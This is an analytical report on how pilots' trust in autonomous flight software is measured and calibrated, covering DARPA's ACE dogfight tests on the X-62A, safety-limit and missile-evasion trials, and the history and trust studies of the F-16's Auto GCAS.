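Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried to measure pilots' trust during a dogfight. The experiment involved nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. The pilots did a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their jet against an opponent. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their mental workload from moment to moment, and scored the management task.

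Three of the measurements looked promising as signs of trust, and the researchers checked them against conventional trust ratings. Each could also be explained by something other than trust.

| Measurement | Why it might show low trust | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | The pilot switches the agent off | The agent really was flying badly |
| Cross-checking | The pilot often looks up from the task to check the agent | The fight has become more dangerous |
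| Workload | Worrying about the agent takes effort | The management task has become harder |

Highland and colleagues acknowledged a larger gap. Future work would still have to sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust.

Eye tracking alone can't show whether a pilot's trust in an agent is well calibrated. Suppose an agent's mistakes become impossible to correct after five seconds, and the pilot glances up every ten. The pilot will catch half of them in time. If the agent makes one mistake in every 10 fights, one fight in 20 will have an uncorrected mistake. If it makes one in every 1,000 fights, that falls to one in 2,000. The eye tracker would record the same behaviour in both cases, though glancing up so rarely would be reckless with the first agent and might be sensible with the second. Researchers also need the agent's error rate, and they can't safely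 control it in a live dogfight by planting dangerous errors.

The trust measured in a flight test can also depend on who is actually flying. In early trust flights for DARPA's ACE programme, test pilots rode in an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer fitted with sensors at the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls according to the AI's decisions, so that the pilot under study experienced the flight as if the AI were flying, according to TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*. This exposed the pilot under study to real acceleration without giving untested software control of a jet. But the safety pilot would presumably refuse to fly into the ground, so some of the trust that the sensors picked up may have been trust in the safety pilot.

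DARPA planned to move this work to the X-62A, which software can actually fly. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) announced trust-calibration flights in that aircraft for later that year. *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), which announced DARPA's live dogfights, contains no trust measurements.

#### Directing the pilot's attention

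Kyle Smith of Edwards Air Force Base and Thomas Schnell, who also worked on the 2022 study, tried to change where pilots look. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, pilots did tasks related to the fight during live combat manoeuvres, with and without a system for calibrating their attention. The agents were "simulated to be in control" of the aircraft. With the system, the pilots did their tasks better, trusted the agents more and had a lower workload.

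The published summary leaves out how many pilots flew, how large the changes were and how the system decides when to prompt. A small improvement among a handful of pilots would be a reason to run a larger study, while a large and consistent one might be a reason to redesign cockpits.

The rule that triggers prompts also affects calibration. A system could prompt the pilot whenever too long has passed since the last look outside, which would build a steady habit of checking. Or it could prompt only when the fight looks dangerous, but pilots might then learn that no prompt means no danger, and look up less. That would be automation bias towards the prompting system, and measured trust would be higher and measured workload lower until the system missed a danger.

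Higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated. Suppose an agent handles 80 per cent of fights safely. Prompts that raise one pilot's estimate from 60 to 80 per cent correct 20 points of undertrust, while prompts that raise another's from 80 to 95 per cent create 15 points of overtrust. Both pilots would report more trust, and both might do better at the management task because they spent less time watching the agent. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to compare each pilot's trust with the agent's record and include flights in which trust ought to fall. Taylor, whose company SoarTech built trust displays for ACE, says such displays must sometimes prompt people to trust the system less, counterintuitive as that is.

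### How trust changes over a flight

Dogfights last minutes, so they show little about how trust develops as a crew gets used to software. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) covers about 200 hours of testing from 2021 to 2023 in a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground could take over.

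Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed the cockpit video and flight data and drew curves of their own trust in the software, from 0 (no trust) to 1 (absolute trust). They drew a second curve for the trust threshold, the amount of trust they needed to leave the software in control. A person intervenes when the threshold rises above their trust.

| Phase | Trust needed | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
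| Taxi | Very low | Mostly let the software drive, though a pilot sometimes took over because it was slow |
| Take-off | Rising with speed | Held a hand over the disengage switch |
| Cruise | Steady | Relaxed, as trust slowly grew |
| Landing | Highest | Got ready to take over again |

A pilot who keeps a hand over the switch during take-off has therefore not necessarily lost trust in the software. A mistake near the ground would be harder to recover from, so the same level of trust may no longer be enough. This threshold from decision theory applies in a real cockpit, and it complicates the measurements from the dogfight study, because a pilot who looks up more often as two jets converge may trust the agent as much as before. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, set out to separate some of these influences by examining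 how the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the tasks in the cockpit affect a pilot's workload.

Two of the test crew's reactions look like undertrust. Just after take-off, any sudden downward pitch alarmed the pilots and reduced their trust, even when it was safe. In tests that rocked the aircraft at increasing speeds to measure its stability, the pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

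The growth of trust in cruise is harder to interpret. The crew had good reason to trust the software more, because it consistently held its path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride, but complacency would have produced the same rising curve. Wang and colleagues also reconstructed trust partly from disengagements and body language, then used trust to explain those same behaviors, so the curves can't independently confirm that low trust causes people to intervene. All five participants had worked on the original tests, and Wang's company, Ribbit, makes the software. The study is most useful as a description of how a crew's demands change from one phase to the next, and it doesn't show how quickly a fighter pilot's trust would change under attack.

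### From simulated dogfights to a crewed opponent

The software for flying the X-62A in dogfights grew out of the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran for DARPA. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials*, a paper from the laboratory, the trials were meant to test whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The fights used only guns, and the agents always had complete information about their surroundings. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE at the time, warned that earlier efforts had been brittle when moved to real aircraft because some solutions depended too heavily on quirks of the simulation.

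In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 flights in which the agents fought simulated opponents at long and short range. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

In September 2023, a crewed F-16 served as the opponent. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and the nose-to-nose passes described earlier. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, spoke of "1,200 miles an hour of closure", which suggests that the reported speed was the two jets' combined speed.

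The F-16 was transmitting its own position and movement to the X-62A throughout. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, Javorsek's successor at ACE, disclosed this at a press briefing that TWZ covered. He said the data was noisier than in a simulation. Valpiani said the arrangement isolated one variable at a time, which is good engineering practice. Still, a pilot in a dogfight spends much of their effort keeping sight of the enemy, and no enemy will transmit this data. Hefron compared the problem to a self-driving car that does well on a closed track and fails in downtown San Francisco.

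Officials would not say who won, and Valpiani cited national security. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that they also withheld the win-loss ratio. Hefron thought that asking who won missed the nuance of the testing, which is reasonable if the purpose was to fly safely near another aircraft. But a pilot deciding whether to hand over a real dogfight to the software needs to know how often it wins, and people outside the programme can only guess how well it fights.

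#### Finding the target without help

In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the things missing from tests on the X-62A. In April 2026, a project called Have Heat tested the X-62A with a real sensor, an infrared pod that detects the heat of other aircraft. An AI agent used the pod's readings to intercept a T-38, a crewed jet trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

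An Air Force spokesman gave a slightly different account of what changed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. He said that human operators had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, while the AI did so itself in the new tests. Hefron ran the programme and his description of a data link between the jets is more detailed, so his account of 2023 is probably more accurate. In both accounts, the agent now needs less help finding its target.

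This is real progress, because an aircraft that can find its opponent only when the opponent helps would be useless in war. However, the claim that the AI did this "effectively and reliably" comes from a vice president of Lockheed Martin, which built both the pod and the agent. The company gives the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force says the T-38 tried to escape or hide, and flying into position behind a trainer is much easier than staying behind a fighter that is turning hard. The tests also do not show whether the agent can identify the right target, because the only aircraft it had to pursue was the one the team had sent up for it. The Air Force expects humans to keep authorising lethal attacks for the foreseeable future, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*.

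### The switch nobody used

The best-known fact about the 2023 dogfights is that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the software. That deserves some credit, because both aircraft were full-size fighters with people aboard and a serious mistake could have killed them, but it is weak evidence about combat.

A safety pilot disconnects software that is flying dangerously, but software can fly safely and still lose. An agent that obeyed every safety rule but let the F-16 settle in behind it in every fight would have had a perfect safety record.

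The team had also removed many of the situations likely to cause a disconnection. It built up from easier manoeuvres to harder ones and fixed problems along the way. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for another planned flight test of similar software, shows how much preparation is normal. The planners of that test required its team to work out every scenario beforehand, script some, try each in simulation, and leave enough space between the aircraft for a safety pilot to recover.

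The numbers are small as well. Kohler gives a total of 21 test flights. Suppose, generously, that every one of them was a fair test and that none needed a disconnection. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5 per cent of the time is:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.13$$

So the record is compatible with software that needs intervention on about one flight in eight. If each flight contained five independent engagements, the upper limit would fall to about 3 per cent per engagement, which is still high for a system that pilots might use every day. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, nearly 5,000 per flight on average. The clean record therefore covers a series of different versions, and the last may have flown only a few times.

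The pilot's switch was only one of the safeguards. AFRL credits a "safety trip system" on the X-62A with letting teams change agents quickly without safety problems. If an automatic safeguard intervenes first, the pilot has no reason to touch the switch. Kohler's statement covers what the pilots did, but a count of automatic interventions would be more informative about the agents.

People can read too much into a smooth flight. In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A for about an hour while it fought a crewed F-16, at times within 1,000 feet. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the 310th Space Wing. KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic* reports that he said afterwards he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. Kendall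 surely knew more about the programme than its public record shows. But the flight showed only that the AI could fly skilfully. It did not test whether the AI could identify a target or weigh the harm of a mistake, and the decision to fire depends on both.

### Testing the limits themselves

The software limits are easier to test than the fighting, because a team can deliberately try to break them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes such a test. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) is about a program that stops the X-62A from crossing boundaries set in advance. Its method uses control barrier functions, which restrict how fast an aircraft may approach a boundary. If $h$ is the margin that remains, such as the height above a minimum altitude, the simplest version of the rule is:

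$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The constant $\alpha$ determines how cautious the limit is. If it were 0.1 per second, for example, a jet 5,000 feet above the minimum could descend at up to 500 feet per second. At 500 feet above the minimum, it could descend at only 50 feet per second, and at the minimum it could not descend at all. The limit leaves the pilot free far from the minimum and tightens gradually as the jet approaches it. In the version that flew, the program blended the pilot's commands smoothly with those of a backup controller.

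During the September 2024 flights, a human pilot supplied the commands and tried to break the limits. The program passed all 14 test points. This is stronger evidence than an unused switch, because the safeguard had to act. A learning agent might still push against a limit in ways that would not occur to a person. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that later tests on the X-62A, in a project called Have Holidays, combined an outside company's agent with rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

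Good limits can make trust in the agent harder to calibrate. A pilot who has only seen the agent fly with the limits in place may credit it with caution that came from them. The pilot would then overtrust the same agent in an aircraft with looser limits, or when the limits depend on missing information. For example, a rule about keeping 500 feet from other aircraft works only if the software has their positions.

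### Evading missiles in an unfamiliar way

In autumn 2025, the X-62A flew a series of tests, called Have Remy, in which agents had to evade missiles. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin, which first developed dozens of agents in simplified simulations. The conditions were varied randomly to prepare the agents for differences between simulation and reality. The best agents moved on to more accurate simulations, and at least five reached the jet, according to Aerospace America.

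There were about half a dozen flights. A two-person crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and started the test. A simulated missile then approached, and the agent flew until it evaded the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back control, as a normal part of every run.

Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes the evasion as successful and quotes a Lockheed Martin executive saying that "the pilot didn't have to do anything". Participants who spoke to Aerospace America were more careful, stressing that some of the missiles were impossible to evade and that the aim was to see whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real jet. They agreed that it did. Nobody has published the share of avoidable missiles that the agents avoided, or how often an agent broke a safety limit. The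 Air Force should be able to calculate both, since Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) mentions more than 100 test points.

Fighter pilots would recognise most of the manoeuvres, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but not all of them. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, recalled an agent turning left by banking right and pushing, where a pilot would normally bank left and pull. The crew floated out of their seats in this outside turn before the jet dived. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating".

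The manoeuvre may have been an excellent way to defeat the missile, but it produced negative g, which pushes blood towards the head and which people tolerate much less well than the positive g of an ordinary turn. An agent that learned only to save the aircraft would not take this into account, though it would matter to the crew, especially if they had to take over immediately afterwards.

A warning would at least have helped the pilots brace. Taylor's experimental display included an indicator of the direction and strength of the next manoeuvre, with a spoken alert before high g. The indicator wasn't fully working when pilots evaluated the display in virtual reality, and Taylor expected it to be more useful in real flight, where pilots would feel the g-forces.

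### Should a pilot stop a machine that surprises them?

Wang's crew let the strange turn continue, but the CCA test pilot who wrote in War on the Rocks overrode his agent's inappropriate turn because he worried another unexpected turn might cause a mid-air collision.

He nevertheless argues that crews should judge an agent's unexpected behavior on its merits. If they reject everything they don't understand, he writes, they will lose much of the benefit of having agents. He compares supervising an agent to handling a dog. Javorsek had made a similar comparison years earlier, telling Nextgov's *Critical Update* that working with AI in a fighter is more like riding a horse than a motorcycle, because the horse has a mind of its own.

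Some invented numbers show how far this argument goes. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and 1 per cent are faulty. The pilot finds 90 per cent of the faulty decisions surprising, but also 5 per cent of the sound ones:

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 0.15$$

Only about 15 per cent of the surprises are faults, so the test pilot is right that a surprising agent is usually not broken. But a fault is 15 times as likely after a surprise as before it. Stopping the agent at every surprise is still the better policy if letting a fault continue is more than 5.5 times as bad as interrupting a sound decision. The pilot was right to override the agent on his own flight, whatever the reason for its turn, because the interruption took up perhaps a few minutes of testing and a collision could have killed people.

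Another reason to stop surprises near friendly aircraft is that other pilots plan their flying around where they expect a drone to go. An unexpected turn can therefore cause a collision even if the agent's reasoning was sound. Surprises are also more likely in conditions unlike those the agent trained in, where its past record is least informative. The operator may not have time to judge whether a surprising move is a good one. The preplanned heading was useful because the test pilot could command it without first working out what had gone wrong.

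When a missile is a few seconds away, interrupting a good evasive manoeuvre may lose the jet just as surely as letting a bad one continue. With the two mistakes about equally harmful and an 85 per cent chance that the agent is right, the pilot should not intervene unless the manoeuvre is carrying the jet towards the ground.

Better information could leave crews with fewer surprises to judge. In Have Remy, Lockheed Martin tested software that checks whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. If the outside turn had already worked many times in simulation, the developers would be familiar with it even though the crew was not. The crew would have much more reason to intervene if the turn had never appeared there. The check fails where the simulation is wrong. For example, if the simulator left out the effects of negative g on the crew, the turn would pass every time.

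## An automatic safety system in daily service

When Auto GCAS takes over a fighter, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, much as instructors teach pilots to do. Because the manoeuvre is familiar, the crew doesn't have to work out whether it is correct or a malfunction. After 12 years in US Air Force F-16s, the system is the best case for studying how ordinary squadron pilots come to trust software that can overrule them.

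The system guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, too intent on a target to notice the height, or unconscious from high g. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* attributes about half of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilots' deaths to collisions with the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same share of deaths but only 26 per cent of losses, perhaps because it counts different aircraft or years.

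F-16s already had software that warned the pilot to pull up. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, the warnings usually came late or at very low altitude, and some were false. A warning also can't help a pilot who is unconscious or misreads it. In 2005 and 2006, a Pentagon safety council reviewed the accident record and found that crashes into the ground were as frequent as before, despite numerous warning systems. Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, add that the council saw automatic recovery as the only way for fighters to meet the Pentagon's target of halving accidents.

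### How the system works

The software locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. It projects the aircraft's path forward and compares it with a profile of the nearby ground built from the map. If the projected path hits the ground, the software waits until almost the last moment when the aircraft can still recover. Then it rolls the wings level, pulls 5 g, and returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

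The first version, in 1984, used a radar altimeter and had no map. A radar altimeter measures the height above the ground directly below, so it gives little warning of a mountain ahead. Engineers added the map between 1990 and 1992.

Pilots get some notice of an intervention from two chevrons on the head-up display, the glass screen in their forward view, which move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery. The pilot can also override the manoeuvre. A related function lets a pilot who is conscious but disoriented trigger a recovery by pressing a button. In *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Jedick describes trying it as a flight surgeon. The F-16 he was in rolled upside down at about 20,000 feet and dived at 30 degrees, then the pilot pressed the button and the computer took over.

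### A budget of a second and a half

Nuisance activations were the main threat to pilots' acceptance. Earlier attempts to prevent them had been based on height above the ground, but in 1997 the F-16 test team, working with Sweden, tried using time instead. Pilots flew at terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, and the engineers used the ratings to tell whether a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

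The results fitted a single rule. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which an aggressive pull-up would still just miss the ground. Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget:

$$0 \le t_{\text{last possible recovery}} - t_{\text{activation}} \le 1.5 \text{ s}$$

If the difference is negative the aircraft hits the ground, and if it exceeds 1.5 seconds the pilot is annoyed.

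A simplified calculation shows why time works better than height. Suppose an F-16 is flying at 800 feet per second, about 545 mph, over flat ground with its wings already level. A 5 g pull-up leaves roughly 4 g to bend the path upwards, since gravity takes up the rest. The path is then part of a circle with a radius of about 4,970 feet, and the height lost depends on the dive angle $\gamma$:

$$\text{height lost} = \frac{v^2}{4g}\,(1 - \cos\gamma)$$

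| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 seconds before it | Highest acceptable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 75 feet | 210 feet | 285 feet |
| 45 degrees | 1,455 feet | 850 feet | 2,305 feet |

Starting every recovery at 1,000 feet would be too late to save the aircraft in the steep dive. In the shallow dive, it would be more than six seconds earlier than necessary, and the pilot would consider it a nuisance.

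The budget is also why the recovery has to be fairly violent. Recovering from the steep dive at 3 g would take twice the height, so the system would have to act about 2.6 seconds earlier, which is more than the whole budget. Pilots wanted a recovery that used much of the aircraft's ability to turn, and only such a recovery could start late enough to satisfy them.

Once the engineers had the figure, they could treat trust as a matter of accuracy. The software's estimates of the aircraft's position, the height of the ground and how well the jet will pull up are never exact, so it has to start the recovery early enough to allow for errors in all three. Niedober and colleagues report that the 1.5 seconds became the total allowance for those errors. In the example, a 100-foot error in height uses up 0.18 seconds of the allowance in the steep dive and 0.72 seconds in the shallow one, where the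 jet is descending more slowly. Engineers can check whether the system's map is accurate enough to keep the total under 1.5 seconds, even if they can't tell whether pilots will trust the system.

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues describe 1.5 seconds as the point at which the system acts, not as an upper limit. The two accounts agree if the designers set the system to act at the upper limit. A system with better maps and sensors could wait longer.

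The comfort limits came from test pilots who had dived at the ground on purpose. Squadron pilots may differ, but much of the difference would be harmless. Niedober and colleagues found that pilots pull up earlier when turbulence or poor visibility makes them unsure, so in those conditions they will usually act before the software does. Pilots are more likely to object if they are bolder than the test pilots, or if they press an attack lower than they would have dived in a test.

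### Why avoiding the ground came third

The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, their second was that it not impede the mission, and their third was that it avoid collisions. Ranking collision avoidance last looks odd, since it is the system's only purpose.

The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version would prevent every ground collision when switched on, but acts early so often that pilots turn it off for 20 per cent of their flying. It would prevent 80 per cent of collisions. A version that misses 2 per cent of collisions but is left on for 95 per cent of flying would prevent about 93 per cent. These figures are invented, but the developers had already seen some pilots turn off ground warnings because of nuisance alarms.

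Avoiding harm ranks first because almost all flying involves no imminent collision. A fault that jerked the controls on one flight in 10,000 would endanger far more crews than the system could save. Under this ranking, software that has lost track of the aircraft's position should leave the pilot in control, even though a few of those pilots will then hit the ground.

### What test pilots and engineers thought

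Before the system went into service, a test team flew it for 141 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some of them among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Few people can have had as much direct experience of an emergency system as this team, which averaged about one recovery every five minutes.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) combined an online survey with interviews of 15 test pilots who knew Auto GCAS well. The interviews lasted 20 to 60 minutes, and the researchers looked for common themes. Avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust. They also valued the chevrons, the familiar pull-up, and the system's performance in tests. Koltai and colleagues report that pilots said Auto GCAS does not act before they would, which was the aim of the nuisance budget.

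The pilots knew the engineers and managers, mostly trusted them strongly, and said this had raised their trust in the system before they flew it. That was reasonable, since competent engineers are more likely to build something that works. Squadron pilots don't usually know the engineers, so they would need another basis for trust.

Niedober and colleagues asked 15 of the engineers how much automation they would accept, on a ten-level scale. Eighty per cent chose the level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did, as did about 65 per cent of the pilots. The researchers see this as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots. But only 46 per cent of the engineers predicted that pilots would choose that level, so the two groups may simply have had similar preferences.

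The studies give better evidence of why people trusted Auto GCAS than of whether they trusted it the right amount. Everyone interviewed had helped to develop or test it. Mark Skoog of NASA co-authored all three papers. He had been working toward the technology since the 1980s, when he investigated crash sites, according to a profile by the Service to America Medals, which honour US federal employees. His involvement gave the researchers access to a small and busy community, but a sceptical pilot might have been more candid with outsiders.

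### What squadron pilots thought

Squadron pilots were less welcoming at first. The Service to America Medals profile reports that they did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts. The first save, within weeks of the system's installation, changed many minds.

The Air Force planned a four-year study of how operational pilots' trust would develop, starting at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year, when the researchers interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions had formed and changed, how well they understood the system, and what stories they had heard. They concluded that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. The pilots remained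 healthily sceptical, and reports of lives saved increased their trust.

The pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware. This is good calibration when they are right, because a broken component in one jet is little evidence about the algorithm in the others, but blaming hardware for a software fault can leave them trusting the software too much. Interviews can reveal this tendency, but finding out how often the pilots are right would require comparing their explanations with maintenance records.

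In an online survey of 142 operational pilots, trust in Auto GCAS was related to the pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. Seventeen of them, about 12 per cent, reported that it had activated on them at least once.

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) used answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, presumably the same group, to test the technology acceptance model. According to this standard theory, people adopt a technology if they find it useful, and find it more useful if it is easy to use. Pilots who considered Auto GCAS useful were much more likely to use it, though they may instead have come to consider it useful because they had left it on without trouble. Ease of use had only a medium-sized relationship with usefulness, which isn't surprising, since the system needs no action from the pilot.

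Flight recorders, unlike a survey, could show on what share of flights the system was off, for how long and during which tasks. The reason it was off would matter as much for judging calibration. A pilot may be right to switch it off when a sensor is faulty, but switching it off after a single needless pull-up probably shows too little trust.

#### Flying lower because the system is there

Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who overtrusts Auto GCAS, believing it will always intervene, may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The chevrons could make this easier because they show how close the aircraft is to the last safe moment. Ho and colleagues found in their first year of interviews that the chevrons could change how pilots fly.

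By one estimate, pilots would have to become extremely reckless to cancel the benefit. The designers expected the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of past ground collisions. If it did equally well in future, one dangerous dive in 50 would still end in a crash, so pilots would need to get into 50 times as many dangerous dives before as many aircraft were lost as before. If it prevented only 80 per cent, a fivefold increase would be enough:

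$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.98} = 50, \qquad \frac{1}{1 - 0.80} = 5$$

The 98 per cent figure depends on pilots continuing to fly as they did when those past accidents happened, and Lyons and colleagues note that the design does too. Pilots who deliberately dive close to the limit would create situations that the accident record hardly covers. The habit would also be dangerous in any aircraft without the system. Recordings of how low pilots went on strafing runs before and after 2014 would show far better than asking them whether they now dive closer to the limit.

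### Pilots and aircraft saved

The latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The laboratory's earlier count was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020. The newest figure comes from the manufacturer. When the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch announced a contract on 2 December 2026 to fit the system to Israeli jets, she credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

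Some of the saves are very convincing. Lockheed Martin describes a student in Arizona who passed out during a hard manoeuvre. As his F-16 fell towards the ground, the system rolled it upright and began to pull up, and he woke in time to pull harder. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first save came during a steep strafing attack, when the system pulled the aircraft up a split second before it would have hit the ground. Counting that as a save takes slightly more judgement, because the pilot was conscious and might have pulled up in time.

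The survey suggests that not every activation saves a pilot. It included 17 pilots who had experienced an activation, more than the total number the system has been credited with saving in 12 years, so at least a few of those activations were not credited saves. They may have been nuisances, or recoveries that began just before the pilot would have acted anyway, so "nuisance-free" describes the design goal better than it describes daily service.

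The pace of reported saves has also dropped sharply. The system saved ten aircraft in about its first six years, or roughly 1.7 a year. At that rate, it would have saved about 11 more between July 2020 and December 2026, but the manufacturer's total, which is given as a minimum, implies two. At the earlier rate, a number that low would occur by chance only about once in 800 times. Pilots may be getting into trouble less often, the Air Force may be publicising fewer saves, or the published totals may be out of date.

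None of these counts includes aircraft that hit the ground with the system switched on. In the laboratory's earlier account, an Air Force specialist said Auto GCAS had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's main F-16 models. Checking that claim would require the number of failures and the hours flown, as well as the number of saves. Still, a dozen aircraft is a lot for a software update to save, and pilots had kept dying in ground collisions for years despite the warnings.

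### Where it cannot help

Auto GCAS needs an accurate position from satellite navigation and an accurate terrain database. It doesn't prevent collisions between aircraft, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses.

Auto GCAS may also be unavailable after a computer failure. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V pilot flying at night reported that his mission computer had failed and that he couldn't see his flight path or determine his altitude. He radioed that he was ejecting, and the jet was lost at sea. It did not have Auto GCAS, and FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the air force pressed the United States to deliver the system faster. But a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on its absence. He explained in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS uses data from the same computer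 and can't work if that computer fails. A single fault could therefore disorient the pilot and disable Auto GCAS at the same time.

The system would probably have helped a month earlier, when another Taiwanese pilot passed out in a high-g manoeuvre and his jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's repeated radio calls woke him. Taiwan had wanted Auto GCAS since a fatal crash in 2018, but its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which need new wiring and a special computer. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that the United States released new flight-control software in July for both countries to test.

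Reluctance to pay also caused some of the delay. Koltai and colleagues heard that combat systems tend to get money before safety systems, and that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. They also heard a saying that hitting the ground "weeds out the weak". Advocates of Auto GCAS won funding partly by presenting it as an improvement in combat as well as safety. Thirty years passed between the first research and the system's entry into squadron aircraft, so an air force can undertrust a system for much longer than any pilot could.

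### Would the same approach work for weapons?

The method behind the nuisance budget should work for other systems. Engineers can measure in flight how much interference pilots accept, set a numerical limit, and design to it. A tactical autopilot could show its next move in advance, as the chevrons do, and pilots could see it work hundreds of times before they relied on it. Limiting a tactical autopilot to familiar manoeuvres is harder. An unusual way of pulling up offers little advantage, but the outside turn that sickened the Have Remy crew may have been the best way to escape the missile.

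The purpose of Auto GCAS is also unusually clear. No pilot wants to hit the ground by accident, and software can predict from the aircraft's path whether that will happen. A weapon system has to determine whether a contact is hostile and whether an attack is worth the risk to others, and even a perfect prediction of the missile's path would not answer either question.

Pilots also have the right incentives to judge a system that prevents crashes into the ground. They suffer from both needless pull-ups and crashes, so their own comfort limit was a fair way to decide how early the system should act. If engineers used the same method for software that restrains air strikes, operators would say how much interference with an attack they could tolerate. But most of the errors would harm people on the ground, who would have no part in the test. Commanders and lawyers would have to set the limit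 instead, and operators might find it a nuisance.

Terrain is fixed. An enemy could jam satellite navigation, but could not make the software misread the terrain if the aircraft still had its correct position. Enemies do adapt to an identification system, so good results in peacetime are much weaker evidence of how it will perform in war.

These conditions no longer held when developers tried to extend Auto GCAS to mid-air collisions. The Air Force Research Laboratory successfully flight-tested a combined ground and air version in 2017. It was ready for service, but the aircraft lacked a suitable encrypted data link for sharing their positions. In these mid-air encounters, both pilots want to avoid a collision and both aircraft cooperate, as the X-62A's opponent did in 2023, but a real enemy will not cooperate.

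Visible saves may be the hardest advantage for other systems to reproduce. A rescued pilot can describe what happened, sometimes with a video of the last few seconds, whereas a decision-support system that correctly advises against an attack leaves nothing comparable to watch. By September 2016, pilots could watch a cockpit recording from the jet of a colleague who had lost consciousness. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) counts this as the fourth confirmed save. These stories matter because hardly anyone experiences a save personally. With 1.7 saves a year among some 600 aircraft, and about one pilot per aircraft, a pilot's chance of being saved in ten years is around 3 per cent.

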